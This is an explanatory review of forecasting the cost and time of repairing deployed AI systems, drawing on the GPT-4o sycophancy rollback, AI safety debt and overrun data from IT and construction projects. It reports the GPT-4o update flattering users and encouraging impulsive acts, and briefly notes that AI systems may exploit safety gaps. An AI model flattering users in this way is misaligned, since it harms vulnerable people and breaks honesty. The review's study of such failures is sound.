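# Forecasting how long and how much AI safety remediation will really cost

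## What repairing a deployed AI system involves and what an estimate covers

Safety remediation is work done on an AI system after release to bring it up to the level of safety it was supposed to have. Someone usually has to forecast how long the work will take and what it will cost, because a manager needs a budget or a regulator wants a deadline. Researchers have compared forecasts with results for decades in construction, defence and software. There appears to be no published dataset that pairs estimates with outcomes for AI safety repairs, so any judgement about whether these forecasts run low or high has to rely on single cases and on comparable work in other fields.

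On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to roll the update back on 28 April, and by 2 May users had an earlier version again. This can be counted as a safety problem because OpenAI itself raised mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns, and because the model had missed a written standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. Some standard of this kind is needed to define what counts as repaired.

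OpenAI began rolling back the GPT‑4o update three days after releasing it, and users had the older model within a week of the release. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed further work, including changes to core training techniques and to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), more guardrails, and wider testing by users. The rollback removed the bad update but did not give OpenAI a way to train the next model without the same fault. A forecast of one week would have been right about the rollback but would not have covered the changes to training.

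### The kinds of work

Engineers can attack a fault at several points, and the choice decides who does the work and whose budget pays for it.

The quickest job is usually adding a filter, which is software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks some of it. A filter doesn't change the model, so the product's own engineers can build one, even at a company that only rents the model from someone else. Finishing the job is better defined as meeting a target, such as stopping 99 percent of a fixed set of bad requests while turning away very few good ones, than as simply running the filter on all traffic. Even that result holds only until people find new wordings, so the filter's owner tends to keep paying for it.

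Retraining changes the model itself, and usually only the developer can do it, because the developer holds the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training data. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI as saying that it starts with a pre-trained base model and fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal answers. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Retraining is finished when the new version passes the tests that the old one failed and is no worse at anything else that matters.

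The second condition is the one that is easy to leave out of an estimate. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, describe "correction cascades", in which a fix to one part of a system produces new faults in another. Their illustration is a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. The team adjusts its threshold so that it misses fewer of them, and the company's marketing software, which relied on the old threshold, starts sending promotions to the wrong people. An estimate that priced the threshold change and forgot the marketing software would be accurate about a small part of the job. (The illustrations in this review are invented, so they show how extra work can arise and not how often it does.)

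The organisation that uses an AI system is mainly responsible for adding human review or monitoring once the system is running, since it employs the reviewers. Tukur and colleagues list measures such as a switch that lets an operator choose whether the AI acts by itself or only makes suggestions, alerts that go off when accuracy or fairness drifts past a set limit, and logs that let an auditor reconstruct a decision later. Installation is finished when a reviewer can see a bad action in time to stop it, but the reviewers must be paid for as long as the system runs. An estimate therefore has to state how many years of reviewing it includes, because if two forecasters differ only on that, one estimate can still be several times the other.

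A legacy model is one that was released before a given safety requirement existed and is still in use. Internal risk staff or an outside firm audits it for faults and writes a report. Nobody can price the remediation until the audit is over, which is the problem with a single estimate for "audit and remediation". Poor records also add work to the audit. In one of the review's examples, an engineer tries to repeat an old training run but cannot find out how the original team rescaled its data. In another, a team's new model does badly in a trial because training and validation used different versions of a dataset, and nobody had recorded this.

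Whoever runs a service can also restrict or withdraw it, sometimes within hours if customers reach it over the internet, but they can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Withdrawal is complete only when every user has stopped, so the operator needs to know who the users are. Tukur and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for teams or programs that use a model's output without its makers knowing, such as a marketing department that quietly reuses a model built to sort customer complaints. The GPT-4o rollback was a partial withdrawal, and having an earlier version to restore must have helped OpenAI. A hospital or bank that withdraws its only model also has to pay for another way to do the work in the meantime.

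Companies often do these jobs in sequence. A company restricts a feature in the first hours, adds a filter in the first weeks and retrains the model over months, and it may call any of the three "the fix".

### AI safety debt

A repair estimate covers one fault, but many systems have several known gaps that their owners have put off closing. In *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps that have built up between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. People can disagree about what a system needs, so the workable standard is what has been claimed about it. If a company says that its AI cannot move money without a person's approval, then the system needs whatever would make that true. Oddly, this means a company can reduce its debt by claiming less.

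The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in a 1992 report on a portfolio management program. He compared shipping quick, imperfect code to taking on a debt that developers should soon repay by rewriting the code. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor to machine learning, arguing that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of their own.

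The debt has a principal, which is the cost of closing a gap when it arises, and interest, which is the growth of that cost over time. It also carries exposure, which is the risk that the gap will hurt someone while it stays open. Repair budgets normally cover the principal. Interest tends to appear later as an overrun, when a team has budgeted from last year's estimate. Repair budgets usually leave out exposure, although it is the reason for doing the repair.

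To keep track of all this, Wallich and Douglas propose a register of "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence that supports it and the organisation's decisions about it. The contents of each part can be illustrated with a chatbot that its maker later turns into an agent, a system that can use tools such as email and a web browser.

Suppose the claim reads "harmful output will not reach the point of causing damage", and the company wrote it when the product could only produce text. The evidence might have been a set of tests in which people tried to get harmful answers out of the chatbot, together with the fact that a human read every answer before acting on it. Then the chatbot gets its tools. The claim and the test results haven't changed, but the evidence is now out of date, because the tests covered only words and the chatbot can act without a human reading its output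 first. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Wallich and Douglas list early assessment of this kind of decay as an advantage of their register over existing governance methods.

The principal is the cost of making the claim true again. In this case, the company needs a new set of tests for actions, a system of permissions, and a monitor for the agent's tool use. Interest builds up as the company adds tools and customers build their own routines around the agent, since each addition must be tested and might be broken by a new restriction. The exposure is the chance that the agent deletes a mailbox or sends a confidential file to a stranger before the repair is finished. The last part of the card is the decision, which needs a name and a date beside it so that it can be checked later. The company may pay for the repair now, take some of the tools away until the repair is finished,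 or accept the risk for a stated period. A company that waits because it expects better AI to do the repair cheaply is betting that the principal will fall faster than the interest grows.

A company could use a set of these cards to add up its gaps system by system. If each card also recorded the first cost estimate and, years later, the final cost, the cards would provide the data that forecasters in this field lack.

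Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than the ordinary kind, and each also makes it harder to forecast. One is that the capabilities of AI systems, and the settings in which people use them, change unpredictably. An estimate made in the spring for the agent above may describe a system that no longer exists by autumn. Another is that closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. In that case, an engineer has no list of tasks to estimate from, and an accurate card would have to give the gap's status as "paydown unknown".

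The third reason is that the harm from an unsafe AI system falls largely on third parties, whereas a team that writes messy code mostly slows itself down and so has a motive to clean up. This probably affects estimates as well as behaviour, because an organisation that doesn't bear the exposure has little reason to count it and a strong reason to choose the earliest available definition of finished. The last reason is that adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may look for gaps and exploit them. The harm from a way around a filter can jump within a day of somebody publishing it, while bad code doesn't get worse because someone has noticed it. The financial metaphor is weakest here, since interest on a loan follows a schedule.

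### What research on AI debt has measured

The review by Tukur and colleagues, submitted for publication in July 2026, is the obvious place to look for costs. They searched four academic databases for work on technical debt in AI systems from 2015 onwards, found 1,236 distinct papers, and kept 60. From these they identified 31 types of debt and grouped them into seven classes by where the problem starts: data and libraries, model code, algorithms, architecture, operations, documentation, and testing. Data problems were the most common, appearing in 27 of the 60 studies. Glue code, which is improvised code that joins parts not designed to fit together, appeared in 18, and inadequate testing in 17. The reviewers then linked the 31 types to six safety concerns and twelve security concerns, and matched the types with 34 guidelines for reducing them.

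Tukur and colleagues do not report any comparison between what a repair cost and what someone had estimated. They asked which types of debt exist, how these affect safety and security, and what people recommend doing about them. One of the 60 studies may contain such a comparison that the reviewers had no reason to extract. The evidence may also lie outside their search, which covered peer-reviewed papers that used the vocabulary of debt, "smells" or "anti-patterns" and so would not include a company's record of what it spent on a repair. But they name the lack of standard measures for the severity, spread and resolution of these debts as a critical gap, and they say that their guidelines have not yet been tested in industry. Without an agreed measure of when a debt is resolved, the field can hardly have statistics on how much it costs to resolve one.

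A forecaster can also use the review as a checklist. Most of the 31 types involve work that is easy to overlook, so the forecaster can check whether the budget has a line for each one.

### Measuring an overrun

The basic measure is the overrun ratio, the actual cost or time divided by the estimate. A ratio of 1.0 is on target, and 2.0 is double the estimate. This estimate is called the baseline, and it needs a date because most projects produce several.

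Suppose a company discovers in January that its customer-service assistant sometimes reveals one customer's details to another. Its engineers list the repair tasks, price each one and arrive at a total of $400,000. This is the inside view, an estimate built from the details of one's own plan. The outside view is an estimate based instead on the results of similar work that other people have finished. In this example, the company finds ten such repairs, with overrun ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 6.0.

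Five of the ten repairs cost at most 1.2 times their estimates. If the new repair resembles the old ones, then 1.2 times $400,000, or $480,000, has about a 50 percent chance of being enough, which makes it the P50. Eight of the ten cost at most 1.8 times their estimates, so the P80, the amount with an 80 percent chance of being enough, is $720,000. The engineers' figure would have been enough in only three of the ten cases. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether the engineers meant it as a middle estimate or a safe one. With only ten cases, the P80 would move a good deal if one of the expensive repairs had gone differently.

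Suppose that in March, after looking at the logs, the engineers raise their estimate to $600,000. In June they conclude that a filter will not be enough, and the board approves a total of $900,000 for a repair that includes retraining. The company has spent $480,000 by the time the filter is live, $900,000 by the time the retrained model replaces the old one, and $1.2 million after three months of monitoring without another leak.

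| Baseline | Filter live ($480,000) | Retrained model in service ($900,000) | Three months without a leak ($1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, $400,000 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| March, $600,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| June, $900,000 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.33 |

A project manager can report that a repair came in on budget while a critic reports that it cost three times the estimate, both using real figures from the same project. Differences in reported overruns between organisations may therefore reflect only which estimate and which costs each organisation used.

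Some cells are easy to rule out, such as the 0.53, which divides the cost of part of the job by an estimate for a larger job. The sensible baseline is the estimate people had when they made the decision. If the company chose in January to repair the assistant rather than scrap it, the January figure is the one that could have misled it, even if that figure was later revised.

The harder dispute is over scope. The engineers could say that their $400,000 was for a filter, that they delivered a filter at a ratio of 1.2, and that retraining was a separate project that nobody had asked them to price. The customers whose details leaked would answer that they wanted the leaks to stop, and that a forecast should be judged on whether it foresaw the need for retraining. The engineers have a case if the January document committed them only to a filter, but not if it committed them to a solution. Many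 such documents probably don't specify which.

Ratios of time raise the same questions, and they also depend on when measurement starts. It can start when the fault enters service, when somebody reports it, or when work on it begins. Labour costs accrue from when work begins, but exposure starts when the fault enters service. Exposure and the work may also end at very different times. If the company had switched its assistant off in January, the leaks would have stopped that day, but it would still have had to pay for the whole repair before switching the assistant back on.

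## How far large projects overrun, and why

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has spent more than twenty years collecting project estimates and outcomes with colleagues. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses a recent version of this collection to compare actual with estimated costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. The baseline is the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to going ahead, which corresponds to the January figure in the example of the leaking customer-service assistant. The paper adjusts for inflation and counts costs only until the project enters service, so the comparison omits what the owner later spends on running and monitoring the result.

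Ten of the 23 types give an idea of the range:

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun ratio | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | 16 | 1.34 | 25.0% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27.2% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20.0% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37.3% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% |
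| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2% |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0% |

On average, solar farms cost what their owners expected, while nuclear waste stores cost more than three times the expected amount. But several rows rest on very few projects. The 25 percent for nuclear decommissioning represents four projects out of 16, and the 2.4 percent for solar power represents a single solar farm. More data on decommissioning would be useful because it resembles AI repair in one important way, which is that both involve making something that already exists safe.

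IT projects and hydroelectric dams have almost the same mean ratio of actual to estimated cost. But 37 percent of the dams cost more than one and a half times their estimates, compared with only 18 percent of the IT projects. The large IT overruns must therefore be much bigger than the large dam overruns to produce a similar average.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think projects in general perform worse than the ones in their data, because organisations that keep good accounts and agree to share them probably also manage their projects better. Of the 11,011 projects in the data, only 5,596 (51 percent) overran. Nearly half of the 11,011 are IT projects, so that figure can't represent construction projects.

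The project types with the lowest overruns mostly consist of one standard part repeated many times, such as a solar panel. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines "modular natives", and find a mean ratio of 1.12 for them against 1.54 for everything else. This test is weaker than it looks because they had already ranked the 23 types by overrun, and the four they grouped as modular are the four with the lowest overruns, so the group was bound to do well. It is still plausible that modular projects overrun less. If this holds for AI, a company should find it easier to forecast the cost of putting a proven filter on its tenth product than that of retraining one unusual model.

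### The IT record

Of the 23 types, IT is the nearest to AI repair in the work people do, and it also has the most data. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, gathered records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. They asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, some of them contractors with records from many clients. The other half of the records came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. For 4,677 projects they had both an estimated and an actual cost. (The IT row in the 2026 table probably contains most of the same projects, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.)

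The median estimate for these projects was $0.7 million, so most are not megaprojects, and that figure is closer to the likely price of an AI repair than the price of a dam is. The worst ratio of actual to estimated cost, 280, came from a small job to customise workflow software, which its owner budgeted at $1,500 and which cost $425,000.

For the IT projects in this set, the median ratio of actual to expected cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, which contradicts several earlier and smaller studies. A minority of very expensive failures raised the mean. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are common enough to dominate the mean.

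Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law describes the projects that cost more than twice their estimates. For an overrun ratio x above 2, the fitted density is

p(x) = 0.65 × (x/2)^−2.3

The exponent, 2.3, sets how quickly large overruns become rare, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. Adding up everything beyond a given ratio lowers the exponent by one, so among IT projects that more than double their estimate, the share with a ratio above x is (x/2)^−1.3. About 41 percent of these projects therefore exceed four times the estimate (2^−1.3), and about 12 percent exceed ten times (5^−1.3).

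There were 495 projects in the tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give this as 26.5 percent of the observations, but 495 is only 10.6 percent of the 4,677 projects with cost data. (The larger figure may be a share of the projects that ran over at all.) Using the lower figure, the curve implies the following:

| Actual cost exceeds | Share of the projects that more than double | Out of 1,000 IT projects |
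|---|---|---|
| 2 times the estimate | 100% | 106 |
| 4 times | 41% | 43 |
| 10 times | 12% | 13 |
| 20 times | 5% | 5 |

Each time the threshold doubles, 41 percent of the projects above the old threshold are also above the new one. With a bell curve, that share would shrink at each doubling, which is why nobody is three times the average height. A manager who assumes cost overruns follow a bell curve would treat a ratio of ten as practically impossible, but under the power law about one project in 77 reaches it. If the $400,000 repair in the previous section behaved like these IT projects, it would have about one chance in 23 of costing more than $1.6 million.

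The curve also shows how much of the average comes from the tail. Projects that more than double have a mean ratio of 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7. Since they are 10.6 percent of the total, they contribute about 0.9 to the overall mean of 1.8, so the other 89 percent must average about 1.0. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found the same pattern earlier, with an average overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 IT projects and one project in six averaging 200 percent. One sixth of 200 is 33, so the other five sixths must have averaged about 8 percent under budget.

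The exact numbers in the tail are uncertain. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues refitted the curve to thousands of random resamples of their data, the exponent averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Within one standard deviation of that average, the share of tail projects above ten times the estimate ranges from 8 to 16 percent. Real projects above a ratio of ten were more common than the curve predicts, so the bottom rows of the table are more likely to be too low than too high. The general shape looks more secure, because small, medium and large projects had similar tails, and so did government projects and those of the participating firms.

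An exponent below 2 would mean that the average overrun has no fixed value, because every larger sample tends to include a new worst case big enough to pull the average up. Flyvbjerg and colleagues got exponents below 2 when they fitted only the far end of the tail. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a follow-up that compares all 23 types, reaches this result for IT as a whole. Its scale is lower by 1, so the earlier 2.3 would be 1.3, and the average has no fixed value at 1 or below. IT is the only type in that range. No real repair has an infinite cost, since somebody eventually stops paying, but in practice the average of past overruns is a poor guide to the next one.

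An organisation that has done ten repairs without a disaster has only weak evidence that disasters don't happen. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the expected worst overrun in a set of n projects grows roughly as n^0.77, so a company that has done a hundred repairs should expect its worst overrun to be about six times as large as that of a company that has done ten.

Two features of the data probably make IT projects look better than they are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded projects that their owners terminated, because organisations tend not to record the final costs of abandoned work. The researchers expect that including these projects would make the results worse. The equivalent in AI would be a company that gives up on a repair and withdraws the model, after which the failed repair disappears from the record. The researchers also measured only whether a project kept to its budget,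 not whether the finished system did what its users needed, so the data don't show when a team hit its budget by delivering less.

### Time

Data on time are much scarcer than data on cost, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues had estimated and actual durations for 962 of the IT projects. Time overruns also followed a power law, with an exponent of 3.3 for ratios of actual to estimated duration above 1.08, so the tail is thinner than the one for cost. The fitted curve implies that, of the projects that ran more than 8 percent late, about 24 percent took more than twice as long as planned and 5 percent took more than four times as long. One likely reason is that an organisation in a hurry can put more people on a late project, which limits the delay but raises the cost.

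For the typical project, however, the schedule may be less reliable than the budget. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun, but that projects took 24 percent longer than expected on average. Eighteen percent of the projects ran more than 25 percent over budget, as did 41 percent of data management projects, which is discouraging for AI because much of the repair work involves data. Average cost risk rose by 4.2 percentage points with each additional year of duration. Long projects may simply be harder, so this doesn't prove that splitting a repair into short stages would make it cheaper.

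### How one fault might multiply

To explain the power law, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. They borrow the idea from models of forest fires, in which the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand next to each other. Many small, unrelated mishaps would tend to cancel out and produce something closer to a bell curve.

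The researchers tested the idea in a computer simulation of projects with 300 components, each costing one unit if nothing went wrong. About half the components had no connections to others. Most of the rest had between one and five, but one was connected to 25 others and another to 75. The program picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. Every component that depended on it had the same overrun, as did those that depended on them, and so on down the chain. The researchers repeated this 5,000 times. Although the initial overruns were spread evenly over their range, the total costs had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

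The simulation only partly matches real projects. Its tail begins at a ratio of about 29, whereas the real one begins at 2. About a sixth of the simulated projects exceed a ratio of 29, compared with about one in 300 real projects on the fitted curve. The simulation shows that connections between components can turn ordinary faults into a power law, but its projects overrun far more severely than real ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that they have not tested the mechanism empirically.

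This mechanism is still the most useful idea in the study for forecasting a repair. The "correction cascades" that Tukur and colleagues describe in AI systems are the same process on a smaller scale. If the mechanism is right, the number of things that depend on the faulty part should predict the risk of an extreme overrun better than the size of the fault does. An engineer could count those dependencies before starting the repair, if the company knows what they are.

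### Optimism about one's own work

The cascade explains why some overruns are huge. Other explanations concern the people who make the estimates. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for cases where a person knows that most similar projects have run late but is confident that their own will go to plan. Such a person has the information needed for an outside view but forecasts from the inside view.

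For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in the last semester of their honours theses. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand the thesis in. They also asked for one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

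The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, about 1.6 times as long. Only 30 percent finished by their best-guess date. Their worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and 49 percent of the students met them, so the worst case was really about a P50. These averages leave out four students who hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

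Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Estimates that are consistently low but in the right order can be corrected by adding a percentage, which is the idea behind the forecasting method in the next section. Asking students for pessimistic predictions reduced the bias but didn't improve accuracy. The pessimistic dates were off by 23.2 days on average, and the best guesses by 22.6.

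In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting how long a task would take. Participants talked mostly about how the task would go and said little about earlier ones. When they explained why they had missed past predictions, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to recur. Such explanations may be true, but a team whose last repair was late because a supplier went bankrupt should still expect something else to delay the next one. The optimism disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction. Observers who predicted other people's completion times expected them to take too long, so an outside auditor might well overestimate how long a company's repair will take.

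Buehler and colleagues also mention a 1970 study of professional engineers, who consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. The engineers made their predictions as a group, but working in groups doesn't seem to reduce optimism. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes two studies by Buehler and other colleagues that followed hundreds of business students and found that people working in groups were even more optimistic than individuals.

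The psychological explanation fits delays better than cost overruns. Most of the students were late, and public-sector IT projects run late on average, but the typical IT project keeps to its budget. People may be less optimistic about money than about time. Or budgets may be easier to protect, since a team can drop features when money runs low but can't recover a missed month.

### Low estimates on purpose

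Unlike the students, people who propose large projects often stand to win money by giving an optimistic forecast, and some have admitted to giving figures they knew were too low. Researchers call this strategic misrepresentation. Much of the evidence comes from interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, which *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes at length. One planner told Wachs about repeatedly lowering the cost estimate and raising the passenger forecast for a transport project because a local politician wanted to win a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician told the press that the staff had made a mistake.

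Flyvbjerg and two colleagues heard similar accounts in interviews published in 2004. One planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that a high figure makes national funding less likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' most dramatic example is the Sydney Opera House. They say its promoters built it on lies, and it cost about 15 times its estimate.

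Interviews like these establish that some people deliberately understate costs, but we can't tell from them how common this is. People who lied may be reluctant to admit it, and those who agree to talk may not be typical. Wachs calls the abuse of forecasts nearly universal, but his evidence comes from public transport, where cities compete for grants and the official who wants the project often doesn't have to pay for the overrun.

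Some studies of transport projects have found fairly small overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which reviews researchers' explanations for overruns, includes a 1999 Dutch study in which Nijkamp and Ubbels found overruns of 0 to 20 percent in most projects. They attributed these to price rises, incomplete estimates and changes to the projects, and did not think strategic behaviour had much effect. The review also cites Odeck (2004), who found an average overrun of 7.9 percent, with larger overruns on small projects than on large ones.

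### Changes of scope, and the dispute over causes

A project can also cost more because its scope changes as it develops. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) divides researchers into "evolution theorists", who attribute overruns to such changes, and "psycho strategists", led by Flyvbjerg, who attribute overruns to optimism and deception. Peter Love of Curtin University, a prominent critic of the second group, puts less weight on behaviour and more on the project's content and how its organisation handles information and risk.

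In 2018 Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study of 258 transport projects that had made Flyvbjerg well known, calling its findings "fake news". Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors wrote a reply that included a list of fourteen statistical errors they said Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had made. Beyond the insults, the two sides disagree about what the evidence can support.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that error and lying are not the only possible explanations for overruns, because large projects are complex and change for many other reasons. They also argue that no evidence ties either one to the overruns. They object to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, because the design is still immature then and the overrun comes out larger than if it were measured from when the contract is signed.

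Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract is the right baseline for judging the contractor, but not for judging whether decision makers were well informed, so both sides' percentages can be correct. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite planners' own admissions as evidence of lying, and say that they have always treated delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

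They accept that scope changes, bad weather and difficult ground add to costs, but regard these as intermediate causes. The root cause, they argue, is underestimation, because planners know from experience that such things happen and still leave too little room for them. If planners were making honest mistakes about scope, their estimates should be too high about as often as too low. In the 2002 study, 86 percent of the projects ran over, and the average overrun was 28 percent. The rate was even higher among 58 Australian projects that Love himself had studied, where 55 ran over even though he measured from the contract.

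Even an honest forecaster who gives the most likely cost will be too low more often than too high, because costs can rise much further than they can fall. If the ratio of actual to estimated cost follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve stretched out to the right) with an average of 1.28, honest most-likely estimates would be too low about 66 percent of the time. This skew can explain part of the gap between 50 percent and the 86 percent of projects that overran, but it leaves much of the gap to be explained by bias of one kind or another.

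Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cite a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects come in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that the institute's main dataset of 542 projects left out 56 with very large overruns. This omission is serious because overruns have fat tails. Removing the worst tenth of the IT projects, for example, would lower their average ratio from 1.8 to about 1.0, and the overrun would seem to disappear. In a smaller set of 51 projects, whose data the institute's researchers collected by hand, 65 percent ran over and the average overrun was 52 percent.

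Flyvbjerg has the stronger argument on transport, but it is less clear that his explanation applies to IT. His later study found that IT overruns and underruns are about equally common, the pattern he and his colleagues had said honest error would produce. The IT estimates were typically "most likely" figures with little allowance for surprises, and they were negotiated within each organisation, which left some room for both optimism and gamesmanship. If either had been strong, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost should have been above 1.0. Including the terminated projects missing from the data might raise it somewhat. On the current evidence, the very large overruns are the part that needs explaining in IT, and a cascade of connected faults seems to explain them better than a general habit of guessing low.

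Part of the dispute is about words. When the engineers in the earlier example budget for a filter and the company ends up needing retraining as well, Love would say that the scope changed and Flyvbjerg would say that the engineers underestimated it. One way to decide is to check whether similar repairs usually need more work than planned. If filters are usually enough, the team was unlucky, but if most are not, it made a predictable mistake by budgeting only for the filter, even if nobody could have known what the extra work would be.

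Whether low forecasts come from optimism or from incentives also affects what an organisation should do about them. Records of past repairs can help a team that is merely optimistic. They help less when the estimate comes from someone who wants a low figure, such as a product manager who hopes to keep a faulty system in service by promising a quick, cheap fix. In that case it makes more sense to have someone who doesn't benefit from the estimate produce it, or to make the manager's department pay for the overrun. A company resisting a regulator's order has the opposite incentive, to make the repair look expensive.

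## How a reference class forecast is made and how well it works

In reference class forecasting, a team that suspects its estimate is too low uses the results of similar finished projects to decide how much to add. This is a formal way of taking the outside view.

The idea goes back to a committee that Kahneman joined to write a new school curriculum in Israel, a story Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The members' written estimates of how long the job would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the committee's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The members carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

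The expert's answer also covered the chance that a team would never finish, which a forecast built only on completed projects leaves out.

### From a record to an uplift

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of finished projects whose results will guide the forecast for the new one. Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for a public inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, gives an example that uses 274 hydroelectric dams from around the world.

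Next, the forecaster sorts the projects by overrun, as in the earlier example of the ten repairs. Fifty-two percent of the dams overran by 40 percent or less, and about 80 percent overran by 100 percent or less.

Suppose the builder of a new dam estimates its cost at $100 million. If the new dam is as risky as the old ones, $140 million has a 52 percent chance of being enough and $200 million has about an 80 percent chance. In practice the owner first chooses an acceptable chance of an overrun and then reads off the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the estimate. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's curve gives an uplift of 34 percent for a 50 percent chance of an overrun (the P50) and 104 percent for a 20 percent chance (the P80).

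A different sample gives somewhat different uplifts. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, had earlier studied 245 large dams, 59 of which were for irrigation, flood control or water supply and produced no electricity. For the same $100 million estimate, the two studies imply these budgets:

| Reference class | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| 274 hydroelectric dams | $134 million | $204 million |
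| 245 large dams of all kinds | $126 million | $199 million |

Leaving out the North American dams raises the second study's P50 to $132 million. These changes are small, partly because the two samples share many of the same dams. Counting inflation that planners hadn't expected makes a much larger difference, raising the second study's P80 from $199 million to $276 million. So for dams, the choice of which costs to count matters more than the choice between these two samples.

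The overruns in the reference class must also be measured from the same project stage as the estimate being adjusted. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the most common error in these forecasts is to apply overruns measured from contract signing to an estimate made much earlier, which makes the uplift far too low.

The right level of certainty depends on who is paying. Flyvbjerg recommends the P80 or higher for an owner with one project and no spare money, and the P50 for an investor with many projects, since savings on some can cover overruns on others. But the P50 advice fails when the distribution has a fat tail. The average overrun in the hydroelectric class is 96 percent, nearly three times the P50 uplift. An investor who budgeted $134 million for each of a hundred such dams would have $13.4 billion to meet an expected bill of $19.6 billion.

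The mean is the better guide for a large portfolio, but a single project can change it a lot. The Višegrad dam, built in Yugoslavia and Bosnia between 1980 and 1995, had a cost overrun of 5,142 percent. Without it, the mean overrun for the remaining 268 dams with cost data would be about 77 percent, while the P50 would hardly change.

When a project has a P80 budget, builders may spend the reserve because it exists. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest splitting control of the money. In the example, the project manager could spend up to $134 million and the funder would hold the other $70 million. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, contractors received a share of the unspent reserve as a bonus.

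### Adjusting for the project at hand

The last step is to ask whether the new project is riskier or safer than those in the class. Optimism can easily return at this step, so Flyvbjerg and Budzier want hard evidence for any adjustment. Managers who want a lower uplift should be able to show that they estimate better than the people who ran the earlier projects, and a belief that their project is unusual doesn't count.

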